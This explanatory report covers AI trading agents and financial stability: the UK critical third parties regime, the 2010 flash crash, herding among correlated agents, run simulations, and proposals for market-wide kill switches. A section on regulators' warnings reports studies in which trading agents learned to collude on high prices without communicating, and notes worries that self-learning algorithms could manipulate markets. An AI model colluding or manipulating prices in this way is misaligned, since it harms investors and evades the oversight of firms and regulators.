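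On 17 November the Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as critical third parties, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock supplies Aladdin, an investment management platform that many institutions use. These additions matter for trading because a fault in a shared platform could affect many firms even if every cloud data centre was working.

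Google's outage came three months after its designation. This does not show that the regime has failed, since the regulators had hardly begun and no supervisor can prevent every power failure. According to ITPro, they used their position to ask Google for more information. A better test will be whether they find out why a failure in one zone caused errors in the others, and whether Google changes its design as a result.

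The regime has two gaps that matter for AI agents. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among the nine designated suppliers. A firm may reach their models through a designated cloud provider, but oversight covers only the services that are systemic for the financial sector. The Treasury's July announcement does not list those services, so it is unclear whether a hosted language model would be included. Even if it were, the regime concerns the resilience of a service, and a supplier might have good safety reasons to suspend a model immediately. Regulators would probably do better to ask for notice where possible, and to require firms to show they can manage without the model, than to discourage suppliers from withdrawing a dangerous one.

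The other gap is at the firms, which remain responsible for their own contingency plans, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Regulators could examine AWS thoroughly and still not know that ten trading firms would lose their kill switches if it failed, because that depends on where each firm hosts its control panel and logins. The three regulators are best placed to collect this information because they supervise both the providers and many of the firms that use them.

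## Shared models and simultaneous stops: the 2010 flash crash and recent simulations

Many firms can stop trading at once even when every cloud provider is working, because their controls react to the same prices. This happened in the US flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. The programs involved were conventional trading algorithms, not AI agents.

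### The crash minute by minute

The main official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. It starts with an investment manager, later identified as Waddell & Reed, that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts as a hedge. The E-mini is a CME-traded futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the manager's algorithm sent orders equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

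Times in the table are in New York time. The official figures are quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* and in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko and colleagues (2017). The price data come from a different paper also called *The Flash Crash*, by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.32 p.m. | The algorithm began to sell |
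| 2.41 to 2.44 | The E-mini fell about 3%; traders who bought it sold shares to offset their purchases, so share prices fell too |
| 2.45:13 to 2.45:27 | High-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, mostly among themselves, and ended with only about 200 more than before |
| 2.45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remained, under 1% of the number at the start of the day; CME paused trading in the E-mini |
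| 2.45:33 | The E-mini reopened and began to rise |
| 2.49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent |
| 2.55 | The E-mini was back at its level before the crash |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade many times a second and hold most positions only briefly. When they passed contracts back and forth, the selling algorithm counted these trades as volume. Its rule was to sell 9% of volume, so 27,000 contracts of such trading would allow it to sell another 2,430, although the traders had kept only about 200. *SEC, CFTC issues report on May 6, 2010* (Misunderstood Finance, 2010) reprints the official report's warning that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity in a volatile market. A firm that lets an AI agent size its orders by volume should therefore also give it a price limit.

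By the end of the fall, small sales were moving the price a long way. CME Group told regulators that in the half-second before trading paused, sales of 1,100 contracts (worth roughly $60 million) lowered the price by 12.75 points, or about 1.2%. About 400 of those contracts came from stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. These orders caused the last 6 points of the fall in five milliseconds.

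### How firms' own stops made the fall worse

The worst prices in individual shares came after the E-mini had started to recover. Market makers' systems had paused automatically when prices moved past set thresholds, so that traders and risk managers could assess the market before resuming. The firms told investigators that bad data was their main concern, and many had systems that stopped automatically when data looked wrong.

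Each pause was reasonable, because a sudden fall might have meant a broken price feed or news that the firm had not heard, and a market maker that keeps buying in either case can lose heavily. But the pauses removed the buy orders that other traders depended on. Some sell orders then matched with "stub quotes", which are token buy orders at prices as low as one cent. Market makers post them to meet a duty to quote and never expect them to trade. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

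A market maker could not have discovered this by testing its own stop. In a test on a quiet day, its buy orders would have disappeared as intended, but the price would hardly have moved because its competitors' orders would still have been there.

### The five-second pause

Unlike the firms' stops, CME's pause held back sellers as well as buyers. When a market maker paused, sell orders kept arriving and met fewer buy orders. During CME's pause, nobody could trade, but traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The E-mini reopened with buyers at 1,056.50 and then rose by more than 40 points.

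The evidence that the pause caused the recovery is mostly its timing. In slides presented in May 2010, SEC and CFTC staff dated the rebound from the pause, and CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to supply buy orders. CME also urged regulators to require similar pauses in share markets, where its own pause did not halt trading, and US exchanges now have them.

Aldrich and colleagues found another possible reason traders returned. Reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, had been reaching the market later and later since the crash began. Shortly after CME's pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the reports began to carry a label marking them as late. Traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices were current. The researchers describe the idea as preliminary and accept that the pause may have been needed as well. The pause and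 the labels came so close together that their effects can't be cleanly separated using this crash alone.

### The dispute over the cause

The CFTC and SEC staff blamed the large sale, made when traders were already nervous about events in Europe. CME Group disagreed. It calculated that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and did more than half of its selling while the market was rising. The second point fits the official figures, which show that the algorithm had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2.45. CME had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but its figures make it hard to blame the seller alone.

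In 2015 US authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, a London trader, had contributed to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. Aldrich and colleagues examined the E-mini's order data to the millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices. They consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and their data are consistent with the official explanation.

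Kirilenko and colleagues used records of how each type of trader behaved and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, although many people blamed them. They found that these firms traded in the same way as on the previous three days. The firms kept their holdings small, as usual, so they could not absorb a large sale. A monitor that compared each firm with its own history would probably not have flagged any of them, even in the worst minutes.

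These disagreements are mainly about what started the fall. The withdrawal of buyers explains much better why it went so far.

### When firms with 60% of the buy orders halt

A simple linear model shows how much withdrawal matters:

**Price fall in pence = shares sold ÷ shares that buyers want at each penny below the current price**

Suppose a share costs £10 and buyers want 10,000 shares at each penny below that price. A sale of 200,000 shares lowers the price by 20p, or 2%. If firms supplying 60% of the buy orders halt at the same time, buyers want only 4,000 shares at each penny, and the same sale lowers the price by 50p, or 5%. The fall is 2.5 times as large because only 40% of the buy orders remain.

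The bigger fall may then reach other firms' thresholds for halting. Suppose ten firms each supply a tenth of the buy orders and halt when the price falls by a set percentage. A trader sells 300,000 shares, enough to lower the price by 3% if all ten keep trading.

| Firms' thresholds | Result |
|---|---|
| All at 3% | All ten halt together, and no buy orders remain |
| 3%, 3.2%, 3.4% and so on up to 4.8% | One firm halts and the fall grows to 3.3%; a second halts and it grows to 3.75%; two more halt and it reaches 5%, so the other six halt |
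| 3%, 4%, 5% and so on up to 12% | One firm halts, the fall grows to 3.3%, and the other nine keep trading |

Identical kill-switch thresholds are the most dangerous, and small differences between them do not reduce the danger. Firms could end up with the same threshold by accident if they all kept the default setting in the same vendor's risk software.

The model exaggerates the fall because it assumes that the entire sale meets the reduced number of orders, although part of it would trade before the firms halted. It also assumes that no new buyers arrive as the price falls. But it does show that a milder response would reduce the fall. If the firms with 60% of the orders had halved them instead of cancelling them, the sale of 200,000 shares would have lowered the price by about 2.9% instead of 5%.

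### How AI agents could act alike

Herding happens when many traders take the same side of the market at once. AI agents at separate firms could herd without communicating.

AI trading agents may use the same model and so make the same mistakes. Using different models may help less than firms expect. Wang and Saxena showed models from three companies a fake press release from 2000 that had wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of Emulex, a US technology company, in 16 minutes. All three models sold their entire holding.

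Wang and Saxena also cite research in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how similar their errors must have been:

**Independent forecasters = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)**

N is the number of forecasters and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If N is 10, a result of 1.4 means r is about 0.68. A firm that ran ten such agents to check one another would get much less protection than it would from ten agents with unrelated errors.

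Similar data can have the same effect, since agents that read the same newswire will receive a false headline within moments of each other. Similar prompts can too, and they are likely if many developers copy a popular published design. Two agents with different models may both sell in a falling market if both are prompted to protect the firm's capital.

A shared update could affect many firms overnight. Suppose 20 asset managers used the same model and file format as the fictional bond-hedging agent, whose new version overlooked a minus sign in 62% of test runs. Each agent checks its position every two minutes and saves any mistake to memory. After three checks, only about 5% of the agents would still have the right figure, so about 19 of the 20 firms would be selling futures they did not need to sell. Randomness in the model's answers would make some firms start selling later than others,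 but only by a few minutes.

If all 19 firms followed their runbooks perfectly, but each stopped its agent after it had sold 180 contracts too many, together they would have 3,420 contracts to buy back that morning. One firm could buy back 180 contracts over an hour without much effect on the price, but 19 firms doing so in the same hour might raise the price for one another without knowing why.

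### The ECB research on runs

The European Central Bank published research in May 2026 on whether AI investors would all rush to withdraw their money at once. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) summarise the experiments in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*. Their views are not necessarily the ECB's.

The researchers put AI agents in a simple game about a mutual fund, which pools investors' money. Each agent decides independently whether to redeem its shares for cash or stay invested. Staying becomes less attractive as more of the others redeem. If the fund's investments are strong enough, it can survive even if everyone redeems, so no agent should redeem. If they are weak enough, the fund fails whatever the agents do. In between, each agent does best by doing what the others do, as in a bank run.

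Some of the agents used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. After each attempt, the agent updates its estimate of what an action is worth:

**New estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)**

In an invented example, redeeming always pays £1.00, while staying pays £2.00 three times out of four and nothing if there is a default, an average of £1.50. An agent with a learning rate of 0.3 starts with the correct estimate of £1.50 for staying. After one default its estimate falls to £1.05, and after a second in a row to about £0.74. Redeeming now looks better, so the agent rarely stays again and has little chance to correct its estimate. Over thousands of rounds, almost every agent will experience two defaults in a row.

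In the experiments, all the Q-learning agents redeemed when there was a risk of default, even from a strong fund that they would have done better to stay in. Each had learned the same excessive caution from similar experience, not by copying the others.

The other agents were language models, which reasoned from a description of the game and never redeemed from a strong fund. In the middle range, identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some redeemed and others stayed. *Ex Machina*, the full working paper, reports that when each model received its own slightly inaccurate signal about the fund's strength, they formed a shared belief about what the others would do and redeemed at close to the level theory predicts.

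The game has no order book, falling share price or kill switches, so it cannot show how far such agents would move a market. Its results suggest that a firm or regulator should know how an agent learned to trade, because two agents with the same goal behaved very differently. The researchers suggest that circuit breakers may be needed to limit mass withdrawals.

### Other simulations

Language models did much worse in a later study. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested seven models in games where each agent's decisions changed the financial conditions the others faced. Without special safeguards, 77% of the bank-run games ended in failure, as did 83% of the debt-rollover games, in which lenders decide whether to renew their loans. Nobody had told the agents to cause trouble. Three stabilising measures each improved the results overall, but none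 was best in every type of game.

The two studies used different games, so they do not directly contradict each other. But they show that a model's good behaviour in one simulated crisis is weak evidence of how it will behave in another. Similarly, a control that works well in one simulation may not work in others.

Gong offers a theoretical model of how AI agents could affect a whole market. It links the features of agents to results such as volatility and liquidity. The main features are:

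- how much the agents differ from one another;
- how directly their decisions lead to trades;
- how much they depend on the same infrastructure;
- how much of their behaviour supervisors can see.

Gong argues that these matter more for market stability than how intelligent the models are. This is plausible and fits the flash crash, in which fairly simple programs did a lot of damage. But the paper's data concern how share prices reacted to announcements about AI agents, and Gong acknowledges that they do not validate the full model. The data also provide no estimate of how similar agents would have to be before a market became unstable.

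According to Computer Weekly, Sarah Breeden said in June 2026 that the Bank of England was experimenting with simulations to find out which aspects of an agent's design could cause herding. It is working with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. The article does not mention her reporting any results. If the project can test, for example, whether changing the prompt reduces herding more than changing the model, it would be more useful to firms than another demonstration that herding is possible.

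### Jonathan Hall's and Michael Barr's warnings

According to Jakubowski, Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The argument goes back to his 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, about "deep trading agents", AI systems that trade partly on their own and that human traders may not fully understand. Global Trading reports that Hall also said in 2024 that heads of trading would be held responsible if these systems went wrong.

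In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He named herding as something to monitor.

Some experiments support his concern about collusion. *Ex Machina* cites studies in which Q-learning programs learned to keep prices high without communicating, and another in which language models did the same. In trading, two market-making agents might each learn that keeping a wide gap between their buying and selling prices is profitable. A firm's kill switch would be little help, because each agent's orders would look normal and stay within its limits.

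Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a similar warning in Milan on 16 November 2026. According to CNA, he said that greater reliance on AI models in trading could lead to herding, and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets. He added that even legitimate agents acting for bank customers could speed up a bank run and overwhelm traditional safeguards. Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025) reports that in February 2025 he had linked generative AI to herding and concentrated risk.

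CNA also reports that 87% of the people the Federal Reserve contacted for its latest stability report cited AI as a risk to the financial system. This figure is weak evidence about herding, because their concerns included cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and the possibility that those companies' profits would disappoint.

Both men identify ways that markets could fail, but neither estimates how likely this is. Barr's point about bank runs has the closest experimental parallel, in the games by Fu and colleagues.

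### Could AI agents make trading more varied?

AI agents might also reduce herding. An agent investing over 30 years for a pension fund has good reason to buy shares that a day trader's agent is selling. Agents can read more than a person can, including local news, company filings and a firm's own research, so they may reach different views of the same company.

Variety among agents helps because opposite orders cancel out. Suppose 100 agents each trade 1,000 shares. If 55 sell and 45 buy, the rest of the market has to buy only 10,000 shares, compared with 90,000 if 95 sell and 5 buy.

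The ECB research partly supports this argument. When the fund was neither clearly strong nor clearly weak, identical language models did not all redeem together.

Differences between models' trades may disappear after bad news, when a market most needs buyers. All three of Wang and Saxena's models sold after reading the Emulex hoax. They also cite a simulation in which more capable models acted more alike after reading the same misleading commentary, so improving the models might not make their trades more varied. In the ECB research, giving each model its own information made the models' decisions more consistent. This was an improvement in that game, but giving models different information will not necessarily make them trade differently.

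Giving trading agents different objectives is probably a more reliable way to make them behave differently than giving them different data, provided that firms' risk limits do not override those objectives. A pension fund's objectives may favor buying in a crash, but its agent cannot buy if a volatility limit has just halted it.

### How far the evidence applies to today's markets

These studies describe a market that mostly does not exist yet. In June 2026, trading firms still used autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk tasks, according to CNA. The public's use of agents may be growing faster. Wang and Saxena report that the US broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. This figure does not show how much money the agents control or how freely they trade.

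The flash crash is the best evidence that sensible stops at separate firms can make a fall worse, because it happened in a real market, but it does not show that AI agents would do the same. In simulations, researchers can test agents directly and compare controls under identical conditions. However, they also choose the number of agents, the prompts and the supply of other buyers, so a crash in 77% or 100% of runs is not a forecast for any real market.

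Regulators could start to close this gap by measuring whether real agents tend to trade on the same side. If 100 agents chose independently, each with an equal chance of buying or selling, 65 or more would be on the same side only about 0.35% of the time. If real agents did this much more often, it would be a warning sign but not proof of a shared fault, since bad news gives everyone a good reason to sell. The comparison would be most useful on days of market stress, and it would require firms to record which orders came from AI agents and which models they used.

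## The Bank of England's proposal for a market-wide stop

Regulators have no switch that would stop AI agents at every firm if they found that those agents were driving a crash. On 30 June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets need one. Some press reports misreported her question as a demand or a plan.

### What the Bank's officials said

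The work began with the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee saw little evidence that firms used advanced AI in core trading, partly because firms found it too unpredictable. It expected this to change, perhaps quickly, and asked the Bank and the FCA to study agentic AI in payments and financial markets.

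The committee reasoned that a firm that deploys a trading agent keeps the profits, but everyone bears the cost if agents make markets more prone to sharp falls. Firms may therefore take more risk than is good for the market. The record refers only to monitoring that could show whether "additional risk mitigations or guardrails" were justified, and does not mention kill switches.

MPs on the Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. In a letter they published in April, Breeden replied that the Bank was already running simulations focused on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

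Breeden (2026) raised the market-wide stop in *Agents of change*, a June speech at a European Central Bank conference in Sintra, Portugal. She said that the Bank's simulations with the Bundesbank and the BIS Innovation Hub could explore several remedies: checking whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough, writing public policy goals into the agents' objectives, and asking "whether guardrails are needed, analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches". These guardrails would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

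The stop is one question in a study the Bank has under way. The speech proposes no rule and sets no date. It does not say who would operate a stop, or whether it would halt everyone or only AI agents. Prices alone could trigger a halt for everyone, but stopping only AI agents would require a way to identify their orders.

The press reported the speech in different ways. Computer Weekly wrote that the Bank was "exploring" kill switches, which is fair. Seers (2026), for Reuters, wrote that the Bank had signalled the need for bespoke AI regulation, although Breeden said only that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed". The chamber of commerce AGCC wrote that she had "called for" a kill switch. Financial Institutions News' *BoE suggests AI “kill switch” needed* (2026) instead described a possible duty on organisations to build kill switches into their own AI. UK firms already have a similar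 duty for their trading algorithms.

Breeden spoke about AI regulation again in a video interview that the Wharton business school released on 21 September. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI and Financial Regulation* (2026) introduces the interview as a discussion of how regulators can promote innovation while keeping the financial system stable, a much broader topic than stopping trades.

Nine days later, Popowicz (2026) had a stronger headline, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*. The remarks by Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, quoted in The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026) are less specific and concern advanced AI in general. Bailey wanted developers to test models before and after deployment, and regulators to learn from incidents and then establish "credible points of intervention". A kill switch would be one such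 point, but so would delaying a model's release. He added that formal regulation might emerge over time but was not "the right place to start", so an early rule on a market-wide stop seems unlikely.

In the summary of its November *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of interacting agents. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee also warned of greater volatility as autonomous AI spreads through payments, trading and investment services. These warnings strengthen the case for the study but are not a rule.

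### How existing circuit breakers work

The United States has circuit breakers for the whole share market and for individual shares. The market-wide ones compare the S&P 500 index with its previous close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading pauses for 15 minutes, unless the fall comes at or after 3.25 p.m. |
| 13% | The same |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day, whatever the time |

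The 7% and 13% pauses can each happen only once a day. The 7% pause took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the pauses had calmed the market without causing harm.

US exchanges set a price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes and prevent trades outside it. The band is 5% either side for large companies during most of the day, and 10% for most others. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

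The UK has no equivalent of the 7% halt. Each venue sets its own thresholds for pausing individual shares or contracts, so a market-wide stop in London would be new even if it had nothing to do with AI.

Because these controls react only to prices, anyone can check the trigger by looking at the S&P 500, and trading can pause without proof of a fault. But nobody can tell from a price alone who moved it. In March 2020 investors had good reason to sell, and the circuit breakers paused trading just as they would have for a software fault.

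A price-based control can also miss a fault. Suppose a faulty model makes agents sell shares in 30 companies that each make up 1% of the index, and all 30 shares fall by 15%. The index drops only 4.5%. The bands on single shares would probably catch that fall if it were sudden, but not if it were gradual. A share that loses 0.5% a minute is never far below its five-minute average, so it could fall 26% in an hour without triggering a pause.

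Nor does a pause repair a faulty agent, which can go on selling once trading resumes.

### What a stop for AI agents would need

US rules on short selling offer a partial precedent. Brokers must mark every sell order as "long" or "short", depending on whether the seller owns the shares. If a share falls 10% below its previous close, then for the rest of that day and the next, short sellers can sell it only above the best price that buyers are offering. A price fall triggers the restriction, but it applies only to orders marked "short", and everyone else can keep trading.

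A stop for AI agents could work the same way if exchanges knew which orders came from agents. European and UK rules already require firms to flag orders from algorithms and identify the algorithm. Firms would also have to report whether an AI agent was involved and which model it used. This is harder than marking a short sale. For example, on the fictional desk with the news scorer, a conventional program sent the orders and the AI agent only supplied the scores. The firm could truthfully flag those orders as conventional, and the stop would not apply to them.

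Somebody would also have to combine the data. Members of the Bank and FCA's AI Consortium discussed this in June, according to the Bank of England's minutes. They distinguished fast failures, such as a provider outage that spreads within minutes, from related errors that build up slowly and may be visible only when someone compares firms. One group suggested that firms voluntarily report their AI systems' outputs, and one member wanted standard incident reports. Bailey has also asked for better incident reporting, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause 'bubble' to burst*.

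Such reports would help regulators learn from failures, but they would arrive too late to trigger a stop. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* of April 2025, the Financial Policy Committee planned to rely on surveys, consortium meetings and market intelligence, which would also be too slow. A trigger needs order data from several venues within seconds. Firms will not want competitors to see their positions, so the exchanges would probably have to send the data to a regulator.

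The trigger could combine a price condition with evidence about agents, such as a 4% fall in the index and proof that agents using one model accounted for more than half of net selling. Adding the second condition would distinguish a shared fault from ordinary bad news better than price alone, though not perfectly.

Someone needs the authority to act on the trigger. The Financial Policy Committee is badly placed to do so quickly, since its formal work is organised around four rounds of meetings a year and it has discussed reducing them to three. The FCA can already order a venue to suspend a particular security, but that halts everyone who trades it. The American arrangement may be the most workable, in which exchanges apply a published rule automatically and a named official can extend or lift the stop.

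The stop would also have to work across borders, because an agent in London can sell US futures and one in Singapore can sell UK shares. Milliken and Seers report that Bailey called in November for more international cooperation, especially with China, because "AI does not stop at the borders". He was talking about testing models, and countries that agree on tests may still disagree about when to halt trading.

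A government could cut off foreign agents through the supplier of their model. According to Financial Institutions News, a US regulatory action in 2026 cut the UK off from the most advanced Claude models. Cutting off the model would be a crude way to stop trading, because the agents' open orders and scripts would remain active and their firms would suddenly have to manage the positions by hand.

If a stop applies only to agents, prices keep moving and each firm needs a person or a simple program to take over managing its hedges. The fictional asset manager's runbook allowed 20 minutes for that handover, so a 15-minute stop could end before the handover was complete. During a full US halt, nobody can adjust a hedge on an exchange, but exchange prices do not move either.

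Restarting would also need a plan, because if every agent resumed at full size at once, their delayed orders could cause another fall. Exchanges might begin with 10% of each agent's normal order limit and double it every five minutes, which would restore full trading after 20 minutes. Agents that use the suspect model should stay off until someone has found the fault.

### A full halt or graduated limits

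Breeden's phrase was "limit or stop", and limits may often be the better choice. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) includes automatic circuit breakers among its safeguards for markets in which AI agents deal with one another. A graduated circuit breaker for financial trading could first slow the agents or reduce the size of their orders, and halt them only if that failed.

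The main argument against a full halt is lost liquidity. Agents buy as well as sell, so a halt removes buyers along with sellers. Applied to agents, the earlier linear model of price falls gives:

**Price fall with agents halted = original fall × (1 − agents' share of selling) ÷ (1 − agents' share of buy orders)**

The stop reduces the fall in price only if agents account for a larger share of the selling than of the buy orders. In the earlier example, the sale of 200,000 shares lowers the price by 20p without a stop.

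| Response | Agents make 70% of sales and 40% of buy orders | Agents make 40% of sales and 70% of buy orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20p | 20p |
| Halve the agents' orders | 16p | 25p |
| Halt the agents | 10p | 40p |

A regulator in the middle of a crash may not know which column applies. With these figures, halting the agents leads to a smaller average fall than doing nothing only if the regulator is at least 67% sure that the first column applies. For halving their orders, the threshold is 55%. Above about 71%, a full halt leads to a smaller average fall than halving.

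The regulator could instead block only the agents' sell orders, which would reduce the fall in both columns at first. But a market maker that cannot sell what it has just bought will soon stop buying.

Slowing agents down has some experimental support. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, heavy selling made prices fall about half as much when agents decided every four minutes instead of every minute. However, a market maker slowed by a speed limit cannot update its prices quickly and may offer worse ones to protect itself.

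### Objections and replies

According to the Bank of England's February minutes, some members of the AI Consortium questioned whether AI-driven market scenarios pose any new risk compared with ordinary algorithmic trading. Others replied that AI systems behave less predictably and on a larger scale. If AI adds no new risk, better price-based pauses might be enough. The simulations partly support the doubters, because an automatic freeze triggered only by price prevented most of the damage. Faster pauses would also be much easier to introduce, as they need no flags or shared data.

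False triggers are a serious problem. London's share market is open for 510 minutes a day, so a system that checked for trouble once a minute would make about 129,000 checks a year. If one check in 10,000 gave a false alarm, the system would wrongly stop the market's agents about 13 times a year. If a real AI meltdown happened once a decade, there would be roughly 130 false stops for each real one. Requiring two independent signs, each wrong once in 1,000 checks, would cut false stops to about one every eight years, but falling prices and one-sided selling are rarely independent. A mild first step also helps, because mistakenly halving agents' orders for 15 minutes does much less harm than halting them.

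Traders may also rush to sell before a stop begins. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and closure for the day after 7%. On the system's fourth day, the market fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening and reached the 7% limit within minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the system that evening. AI agents might make such a rush worse, since an agent that can read the exchange's rules could work out that it should sell early, and others might reach the same conclusion.

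The US pauses of March 2020 are evidence that a rush to sell before a halt is not inevitable. The US thresholds are six and seven percentage points apart, while China's were only two apart, so US traders had less reason to fear that the market would close again as soon as it reopened. Graduated limits should further weaken the incentive to sell early, because traders could still sell something after a limit took effect. Keeping the threshold secret would make it harder to anticipate, but would also prevent firms from planning how to manage their hedges.

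If London stopped AI agents from trading, they might instead sell the same companies' shares in New York, use derivatives or arrange private deals. The US price bands avoid part of this problem because they apply on every US exchange. A stop aimed at AI agents would also give an advantage to any firm that failed to flag its agent, since it could keep trading while its competitors could not. Regulators could check the flags against firms' inventories of agents and fine those that mislabel orders, but these checks would catch offenders only afterwards.

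The stop would also attract attackers. Someone who broke into it could interrupt trading at many firms at once, and perhaps profit by betting on the resulting fall in prices. Regulators could require two officials to approve any manual stop, and make it expire after 15 minutes unless both renew it. They could also let each exchange apply the stop through its own systems, so that a single break-in would not reach every market.

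Those measures would not help against an outsider who triggers the stop by publishing false news that makes many agents sell. The best defence is for firms to require a second source before their agents act on news. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, that rule almost eliminated the price fall that could trigger a stop.
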